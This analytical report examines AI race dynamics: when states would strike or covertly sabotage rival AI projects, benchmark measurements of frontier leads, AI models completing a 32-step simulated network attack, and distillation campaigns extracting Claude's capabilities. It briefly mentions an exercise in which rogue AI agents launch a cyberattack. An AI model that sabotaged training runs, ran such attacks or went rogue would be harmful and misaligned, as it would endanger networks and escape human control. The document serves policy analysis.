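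One way diffusion affects this calculation is by shortening the time the state trails. If catching up took four years, the state would lose 240 by trailing, and a strike certain to work would be worthwhile even with no chance of a lasting lead.

Diffusion also gives the laggard a less damaging option than a strike, which is to steal the leader's model. Suppose that theft lowers the laggard's payoff by 20 and closes the gap half the time. A strike that is certain to work is then better than theft only if the chance of a lasting lead exceeds 33%. A laggard that relies on its rival's work would also lose that source by destroying it. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND makes this point about China in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans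 reach AGI first, expecting China to put it to better use. They would then want good spies, and an attack might set China back.

Finally, a strike is less likely to work if the leader keeps copies of its model's weights in several places or has shared its methods with allies. If the success rate were one in four, a strike would be worthwhile only if the chance of a lasting lead exceeded 77%. If the success rate were below about 19%, a strike would not be worthwhile even if a lasting lead were certain. But even if the weights survived, an attacker that destroyed most of the leader's chips and power supply would leave it able to run them only on a small scale.

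| Case | A strike pays if the chance of a lasting lead exceeds |
|---|---|
| The strike is certain to work | 17% |
| It works half the time | 37% |
| It works a quarter of the time | 77% |
| It is certain to work, but the state could try theft instead | 33% |
| It is certain to work, but subordination costs 300 instead of 1,000 | 57% |

All of these figures apply to strikes that start a war. Covert sabotage would bring the attacker much smaller losses. If corrupting a rival's training run means a loss of 10 and removes the disadvantage half the time, it avoids an average of 15 of the 30 lost by trailing. The attacker therefore gains 5 on average, even against a lead that is sure to vanish. Short leads therefore do much more to discourage missile strikes than hacking. Mueller warns that if an attacker has little to lose, there is little reason not to try an attack, however small its chance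 of success.

The risk of war discourages sabotage that would otherwise be worthwhile. If there is a 5% chance that the rival discovers the sabotage and goes to war, the expected loss from sabotage rises from 10 to 20, more than the 15 it prevents. Yet even a 2% chance of a lasting lead would make sabotage worthwhile again, because the potential loss is so large.

### Threatening to sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the fear of sabotage to keep the peace, an arrangement they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. As Mazarr explains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they expect a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence to provoke its rivals into disabling the project. The rivals might start by secretly degrading training runs and go as far as physically destroying data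 centres. Knowing this, no state would make the bid. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being annihilated itself.

Diffusion weakens the threat of a strike for the same reasons that it weakens the case for striking. A threat to destroy a project deters its owner only if the damage would last. A developer that can resume work from copied weights, published methods and rented computing power has less to fear, so it may decide to speed up its work. Critics of racing who welcome diffusion because it makes strikes pointless therefore have to accept that it also makes the threat of strikes less useful for restraining a rival.

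A supporter of MAIM could reply that if everything spreads, no monopoly is possible and there is nothing to deter. This is right if diffusion reaches the newest systems. The case is harder if older models spread freely while the leader's best system, perhaps one that improves itself, runs in a few guarded data centres. A threat against those data centres would be more effective because their loss would be hard to recover from, but the leader would also gain more from keeping the system secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy includes limiting the spread of advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities. To the extent that this succeeds, it strengthens the threat of sabotage and raises the value of a monopoly.

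Mazarr doubts that states could carry out the threat. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither would know exactly when to attack, because there is no obvious point at which a rival becomes too dangerous. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also prevent the strike. Mazarr thinks the result would be a standoff in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. He adds that MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War, when stability came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. MAIM would instead make attacking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

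His objection about the number of targets is strong against an attempt to cripple a whole country's AI industry, but weaker against interference with one important training run, which might need only a hacker or an insider. However, such interference would gain the attacker weeks or months, and the victim would then watch more carefully.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), another RAND paper, Philip Root uses game theory to examine whether the United States and China would sabotage each other. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage. He then adds repeated play, possible preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible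 when he includes the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation, which threaten both countries.

Like MAIM, Root assumes that states want to sabotage each other. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the prospect of sabotage to prevent reckless projects, whereas Root's players carry the sabotage out. Root's game is a prisoner's dilemma, so this outcome is built in. Whether the game fits AI depends on whether a state gains from sabotaging a rival that may retaliate. Judging by the numbers above, it might gain from a cheap attack that the victim cannot trace, but open war would require a substantial chance of a lasting lead.

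### If a lead were decisive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that such an advantage would have to include the ability to undermine nuclear deterrents, so rational rivals such as China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival. Either country might attack the project's data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war.

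Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of such an attack, and they find a problem with each. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but rivals could monitor its energy use, supply chains and researchers. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but that implies a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

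They also argue that locking down American laboratories to make a lead last would give China more reason to attack. If China can steal the results of an American project, it can keep pace, and the project gains the United States little. In the example above, a strike that is certain to succeed becomes worthwhile when the chance of a lasting lead reaches 33%, but that threshold falls to 17% if theft is impossible. Tight security may also make a project easier to destroy in one attack, by concentrating it in a few guarded places.

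The argument gives a government a reason not to rely on winning the race safely. It does not show that superintelligence would bring military dominance, which Katzke and Futerman think would happen only if capabilities leapt ahead very quickly. They expect gradual gains to spread across borders, allowing rivals to keep up.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Thirty years after his paper on the commitment problem, Fearon doubts that AI would cause a shift in power large enough to justify preventive war between nuclear states. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy all of its enemy's weapons in a first strike or build an almost perfect defence against them. He thinks neither is likely, even with AI far beyond human ability.

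A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. A more capable AI would not remove this problem, because it would have no data from which to estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the attack harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its control systems from outside networks and moving its weapons at random. If it chose those moves by tossing a coin in a private room, an AI could not predict them, because it would lack information about how the coin was thrown.

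A perfect missile shield would face similar difficulties, and it would not stop weapons delivered by other means. Fearon suggests that a state that feared such a shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. He cites North Korea as an example of what nuclear weapons can do for a weak state. It has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, but its weapons make it quite safe from invasion.

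Fearon allows some exceptions. AI that could control the minds of leaders or soldiers would overturn his argument, though he considers such AI fanciful. Better targeting and hacking might help a state seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital, or help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. He also expects AI to encourage more nuclear arms racing if it makes existing forces less secure.

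A laggard that accepted this analysis would have much less reason to strike. In the example, if the worst outcome were losing influence or disputed territory, a loss of 300 instead of 1,000, a strike that was certain to work would be worthwhile only if that outcome were at least 57% likely. Nuclear retaliation would also raise the harm from war far above 200, so the strike would probably not be worthwhile at all. Fearon reaches the same conclusion about the leader, arguing that being first does not justify a panicked arms race or an attack on a rival's laboratories if it brings no great military advantage over a nuclear power.

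His case is persuasive about deliberate attempts to disarm a nuclear power, which would require great confidence from the attacker. It is less reassuring about a crisis, in which leaders may have to act on their fears before anyone can test them. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe AI will do, and when, than on what it can do. Rendall and colleagues likewise note that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. They also mention the view that spying would make any advantage short-lived, but this would lower the danger only if the frightened government knew its spies were succeeding.

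Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more optimistic in their chapter of the same collection. They expect major powers to reach important milestones too close together for the first to exploit its position. They also think that uncertainty about how large or lasting a lead is will discourage the leader from any dramatic move. This makes sense, since a leader could waste its opportunity by overreaching. But a laggard may react differently to the same uncertainty, because it cannot rule out that the lead is large and lasting.

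### Making a strike less tempting

Mueller groups the ways to prevent such attacks under three headings. *Protect and preempt* means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by hiding or hardening data centres, spreading them out and keeping spare capacity. It also includes destroying the rival's means of attack, which risks starting the war it is supposed to prevent. *Threaten and respond* relies on retaliation, which requires knowing who attacked. Damaging the attacker's own AI industry may be too weak a punishment, because a state that is losing the race might willingly lose its second-rate laboratories if it could destroy its rival's best ones. *Reassure and reward* makes peace more attractive to the rival through, for example, joint research, sharing technology or openness about what the leader is building.

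These approaches can conflict. A state cannot both protect its data centres from attack and leave them exposed to reassure a rival that it will not seek dominance. Sharing technology may calm a rival but may also help that rival attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one purpose without harming another, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace cyberattacks. He also advises a leading state not to boast about the military power that AGI will bring, though this is difficult when AI companies have commercial reasons to promote that power.

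Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would improve its intelligence about the other's progress, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for attacks and accidents involving AI. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so neither country would face a single moment when it had to choose between striking and surrendering. If a sudden leap did occur, a promise not to attack would be subject to the commitment problem. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, and relies on resilience to absorb such shocks.

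Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take the idea of resilience further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposing that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI whatever course the race takes. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's rapidly changing military AI. They model the strategy on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and do not intend it to win the race or slow it down.

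Resilience has an advantage over diffusion as a reason not to strike first, because nobody has to predict how long a lead will last. A state has less reason to strike if its rival could withstand the attack, or if it could itself withstand a few months of inferiority. In the example, the rival's resilience lowers the strike's chance of success, and the state's own resilience reduces the harm from trailing. However, the protection has to be in place before the crisis, and companies may resist paying for spare data centres they hope never to need.

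### What players did in crisis exercises

No state is known to have gone to war over another's AI project, so researchers have asked people to act out the decision. The longest-running of these games is Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it is a tabletop game with cards and dice in which players take the parts of governments, chiefly the United States and China, and of AI companies such as Alphabet and Baidu. The game therefore covers races between governments and between companies.

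Axios reports that governments in the game sometimes resorted to military action when they saw themselves falling behind. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on a paper by the game's developers, write that runners-up regularly did so. They quote the explanation that a trailing state is likely to feel justified in attacking if no treaty protects its independence, because it may see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. This is the commitment problem again, because the leader cannot guarantee how it will behave after it wins. The players' reactions support the claim that fear of a decisive lead can cause war. They are less informative about a lead that everyone expects to be brief, since the game is built around AI that transforms the world.

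Players in RAND's exercises acted as advisers to a US President. Girven writes that his team ran 52 sessions of about two hours each, covering nine crises, with policymakers, researchers and people from industry. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to about 13 players per session.

One of these crises, Two Moonshots, is directly about first-mover advantage. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of it in *Infinite Potential*. The players first receive intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and wants direct government support. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the players recommend a course of action to the President.

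The players had to judge whether either claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first holder a lasting advantage. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage argued for a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Predd and colleagues found that such beliefs also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China.

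Players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to trade some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Many players also proposed investing more, relaxing energy rules or giving laboratories access to government data, all of which amount to sprinting.

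These results fit the theory, but they do not show that belief in a lasting lead caused the players' choices. Players brought their own beliefs to the exercise, so someone who already distrusts China may both expect a decisive lead and favour a tough response. The scenario also included a deadline and a dramatic breakthrough, which would make almost any group think about being first.

Deterrence is harder when a government cannot tell who attacked it. In another RAND scenario, the Robot Insurgency exercise, rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. *Infinite Potential*, the report on the exercise, found that players needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. A government facing real sabotage might also struggle to identify who was responsible, because a malfunctioning AI, a criminal group and a foreign intelligence service could all cause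 similar damage. It might then retaliate against an innocent state or fail to retaliate against a guilty one.

Exercises cannot measure how likely a strike is. The designers decide how powerful AI becomes and whether an attack works, and players lose nothing by starting a war. A two-hour meeting also leaves out the weeks in which real officials might check the intelligence, consult allies or talk to the other side. Two Moonshots has players advise an American President, so it cannot show whether Chinese leaders would see a six-month lead as a mortal threat or as a chance to copy the technology.

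A better test of the argument about diffusion would vary the length of the lead. Organisers could give all players the same crisis but use intelligence reports to tell some, chosen at random, that the laggard would catch up within six months and others that it never would. If both groups were equally ready to strike, short leads would offer little protection. They could also vary whether theft was possible and whether copies would survive an attack, to test whether players respond to the considerations that matter in the models.

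## Measurements of how far ahead the leaders are

The case against moving first assumes that the leader in AI is only months ahead. Researchers check this by giving models from different developers the same *benchmarks* (standard sets of questions or tasks) and comparing when the models reached each score. Most estimates for 2025 and 2026 fall between three and ten months. The estimates differ partly because they compare different groups of developers, and partly because researchers count the months differently.

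### Months and points

Suppose the best American model scores 60% on a benchmark in January, and its successor scores 70% in April. A Chinese model first reaches 60% in June. China's *lag*, or equivalently the American lead, is then five months, and the capability gap in June is ten points. On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two countries' lines and the gap is the vertical distance.

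Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, whose weights stay private, by an average of four months and eight points.

The leaders take more than four months to gain eight points. Epoch compares eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

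One reason for the mismatch is that progress comes in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly better than GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old. The first closed model to score clearly higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. The lag could therefore be given as either more than eight months or five months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing a follower with the next model below it overestimates the lag, while comparing it with the next model above underestimates it. scaling01 favours drawing a smooth line through each side's scores and measuring the lag between the lines. Epoch counts back to the last day on which the leader was no better than the follower, which gives five months in this case.

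Epoch also counts near-ties as catching up when it measures the lag in months. Because benchmark results are noisy, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of them and treats a follower as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch required the follower to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months instead of four. The eight-point gap includes no allowance for near-ties.

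How much a lag matters depends on the pace of progress. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The length of task the best models could complete, measured by the time a human would need, had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so a follower that far behind can handle tasks about half as long as the leader can. Measured since 2019, the doubling time was 9.8 months, and at that pace a follower with the same lag could handle tasks about two thirds as long.

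### Leading companies

First place among the leading companies changes every few weeks. The table tracks the highest score on Epoch AI's index from April 2025 to May 2026 and lists the model that put each company in the lead.

| Date | Company | Model | Score | Days until another company took the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.3 | 84 |
| 9 July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 29 |
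| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 103 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 70 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 14 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | Still ahead in late May |

The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch's longer count, from February 2024 through June 2026, has 17 changes at the top and a similar median.

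Some of these changes are effectively ties. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than 0.2 points, while the margin of error for each score spanned about ten points. Anthropic narrowly missed appearing in the table. Its Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026 as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.6 points lower. A company can also trail on the overall index but lead in one important field, as Anthropic did in hacking two months later.

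A company that speeds up can therefore expect to lead for only weeks, which supports Arbel and Tokson's view that companies gain little from being first. But the companies are also close enough that speeding up can change which one leads, and Harris and Vickers expect competitors to try hardest when that is the case.

### Open weights and China

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best models by an average of 3.5 months since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely over that period. OpenAI's GPT-4 kept its lead over open models for about 14 months. In 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

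The rise from 3.5 months to four in 2026 is well within the margin of error. The rise in the average gap, from seven points to eight, is even less informative, because Epoch recalculated the index between the two measurements. In the October 2025 edition, o3 was about six points below GPT-5, but by May 2026 the two models were less than three points apart.

The American lead over China looks longer. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed o3, released that April. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours gave a similar figure of six and a half months.

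China is seven months behind and open models are only three or four months behind, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights. Part of the difference arises because Epoch uses a stricter test in the comparison with China than for open models, treating two scores as equal only if they are within one point. The rest comes from American open-weight models such as Llama, which shorten the lag for open models but not for Chinese ones.

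For a state that wants to use AI rather than build it, the lag of open models matters more than the lag of its own developers. When Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, China had access to frontier AI even though its own developers were months behind. Judging such a state by its own laboratories' scores overstates its reason to strike, although it might be unwilling to depend on its rival's companies for the next model.

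### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to score worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found that open models were four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. For most of the benchmarks, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score, in steps of five percentage points.

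The longer figure is probably more accurate for practical work, since customers' problems, like the questions in private benchmarks, are not published in advance. But it could be too high. To keep their questions secret, people who run private benchmarks often test Chinese models on outside companies' servers, and a faulty server can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have helped its models reach high scores early.

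Private tests also raise a question of trust. In *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, an online discussion of the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek in May 2026, one participant objected that American models did best on tests that only the American government could run. The participant would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

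The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement, because a follower falls a day further behind every day between its releases. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, and each one equals the best model available four months earlier. The company is four months behind on release day, almost eight months behind the day before its next release, and six months behind on average. Estimates that compare the release dates of two similar models give the lowest figure, four months. Epoch's estimate for 2026 averages over every day, so it should be higher for the same pair of developers.

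Reports that give the gap as a percentage are the least useful. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, but by only 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% by October.

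The percentage gap between two models' scores depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 5% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. If Epoch had set every score 100 points lower, so that GPT-5 scored 50 instead of 150, the same gap would be 13%. Scores also bunch together when a test is too easy to separate the best models. A 3% gap could therefore reflect a lag of a few weeks or of most of a year.

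### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, stated that the model practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. The journalists also asked seven Chinese and American models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test could not show which of those models was most capable. The job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

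A week after the release, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a less favorable assessment of the model's hacking skills, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Forkast (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The strongest American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

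The Decoder judged these results consistent with AISI's earlier estimate that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking. Both accounts of Kimi K3 can be right, because a customer who wants a website may find no difference between the leader and the follower, while a government that wants to break into its rival's networks would find a large one. The hacking comparison bears more directly on military advantage, and the website comparison on what a company can earn by being ahead.

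### Models the public has not seen

Almost all of these estimates date a model from its public release, although its developer may have been using it for months before then. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* gives two examples of long gaps. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, about seven months before release, and it kept o1 secret for ten months.

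If leaders hold back their models and followers release theirs at once, the leaders' delay should be added to the lead measured from release dates. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to Epoch's estimate, which would put the American lead over China at about nine months. The two months are one author's estimate, and Redwood Research finds that AI companies now tend to release models fairly quickly after training and testing, largely because of competition. Release dates misstate the lead only by the difference between the two sides' delays, so they would be accurate if American and Chinese companies both waited three months.

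A lead in unreleased models does little to help a company win customers, because the company cannot sell a model before releasing it. Such a lead is more useful to a company that uses the model to do AI research, or to a government with early access. Public benchmarks are therefore worst at measuring the lead that would matter most in a fast takeoff.

Published estimates of a seven-month lead would not reassure a rival government that feared a hidden lead of a year, because they don't cover systems that nobody outside the company that built them has tested.

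### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The evidence is mixed on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages also suggest that China is catching up. In the comparison across 17 benchmarks, however, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

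Later figures are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in hacking in October 2026. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test with questions about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. These results do not prove that the lag has grown since July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

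In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the lead was widening from between three and six months to about nine months, but this was a projection, not a measurement. It also compared scores on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The gap is wide, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse.

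Forecasts of this gap that extend a recent trend have a poor record. Jamie Dborin, founder of an AI company, studied how quickly open models had been catching up on the same firm's index and titled his post with the resulting prediction, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Six days before that date, the best open-weight model was still 18 points behind.

Over three years, the lag has fluctuated without a clear trend and has usually been less than a year. This supports the premise that leads are short, but it does not show that they will stay short.

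A government or company deciding whether to sprint needs to know how long the present lead will last. Estimates of past lags instead measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The two can differ greatly if the leader has just jumped ahead, because the estimates don't yet include the time followers will need to match that jump. AISI gives this caveat about its own estimate, which it based on followers matching models from February 2026 and earlier. Two closed models had jumped ahead since then.

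### A lead in hacking, from April to October 2026

The two models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Their lead is a useful case because it was in a field with obvious military value and because outsiders can follow it by date using one test, The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI built. To complete the test, a model must carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, starting from a foothold inside the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

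In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. GPT-5.5 had also completed it by May, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival on this test lasted a few weeks at most. AISI counts the two models' gains among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and also found that Mythos Preview was a major advance, particularly in turning a known flaw into a working attack.

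Open-weight models were well behind. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, four months after that model's release. In the longer attack on the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. It kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking but significantly weaker than the best closed American ones.

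In July, Kimi K3, from an open-weight developer, completed all 32 steps, about three months after Mythos Preview did. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. On average, Kimi K3 reached only step 17, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

Whether the lead lasted three months or was still in place depends on what an attacker needs. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are also cheap. AISI paid about $85 for a run with Opus 4.6 and estimates that one with GLM-5.2 would cost $46. But one success in ten attempts is too little evidence to estimate the true success rate precisely. A real target may also notice the first failed attempt, whereas the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

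GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* records that both leading companies limited access, releasing Claude Mythos and a hacking version of GPT-5.5 only to selected organisations. AISI describes such a lead as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

A government can also decide who benefits from a company's lead. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable, a model it had released widely, and the restricted version of Mythos.

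Defenders had little time to prepare. According to Epoch AI, by late October GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks on users who had not yet received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A follower six or seven months behind the leader can therefore still do serious damage, and finding a flaw early does not help defenders if the fix reaches users late.

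This case partly supports the critics of racing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gained a decisive advantage from its lead, Anthropic's closest rival caught up within weeks, and an open-weight model roughly matched the same feat within months. The case fits less well with the premise that turning a lead into an advantage takes longer than the lead lasts. When a model finds a flaw in a program, the model's owner can use it almost at once, without building a factory or training an army.

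The benefits of a lead in hacking can also outlast the lead. A flaw that defenders repair in May stays repaired when a follower catches up in July. A state that used a three-month lead to plant hidden access in its rival's networks might keep that access for years. This strengthens the incentive to sprint, even if the lead is certain to end.

In 2026, the leaders were companies that, at least in public, put defence first. An army or intelligence agency with the same lead might have chosen differently, and would have had strong reasons to keep its choice secret.

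## Records of distillation, open-weight release and theft

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, extracted hacking skills from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai then published the weights, so anyone could download the model. If followers usually catch up this way, the length of a lead depends on how much they can extract from the leader's models and whether anyone can stop them.

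### What a follower learns from a stronger model

Frontier developers improve their models largely through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts hard problems many times and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. According to an article in the Hindustan Times, this takes more than half of the computing power that American AI companies use, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip much of this trial and error by collecting the leader's successful answers and training its own model to imitate them.

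DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a popular mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But DeepSeek owned both models and could record the stronger model's full output. A company that distils a rival's model may see only part of that model's reasoning, and needs far more data to get near the frontier.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how a follower can also use a stronger model to write practice problems, remove errors from training data, or grade the follower's own model during reinforcement learning. Grading is most valuable for long tasks, such as rewriting a large program in a different programming language, because only a capable model can judge whether the result is correct. All this work runs on the leader's computers, which frees up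 the follower's scarcer chips.

Distillation does not give a follower everything the leader has. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* points out that Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest campaign, did not obtain the source code, weights or training data of Anthropic's Claude models. A follower also cannot distil a model it has no access to, so it has to wait for a release. The distilled model may be less capable than it looks. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios says the resulting models "appear to match" American capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

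Some Chinese executives worry that distillation will keep their country in second place for good. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other companies' models. According to a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase, he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance overtake the frontier. He also acknowledged that going without it was making ByteDance fall behind. His admission is useful evidence that distillation works, because he has little reason to support American accusations, although it also gives him an excuse for a weaker model.

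### Anthropic's disclosures

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies.

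Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This shows how quickly a follower can start to copy a new release, but not how quickly it can catch up, because MiniMax still had to collect enough answers, train on them and test the result.

In June, Anthropic made a new accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* puts the number of exchanges at 28.8 million. In September, Anthropic published a broader report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers hacking, fraud and other misuse as well as distillation. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven Chinese developers that Anthropic accused,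 including Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table shows the main figures, all of which are Anthropic's claims.

| Disclosed | Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Before late February | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Before late February | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Before late February | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
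| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | June and July | Over 3.4 million |

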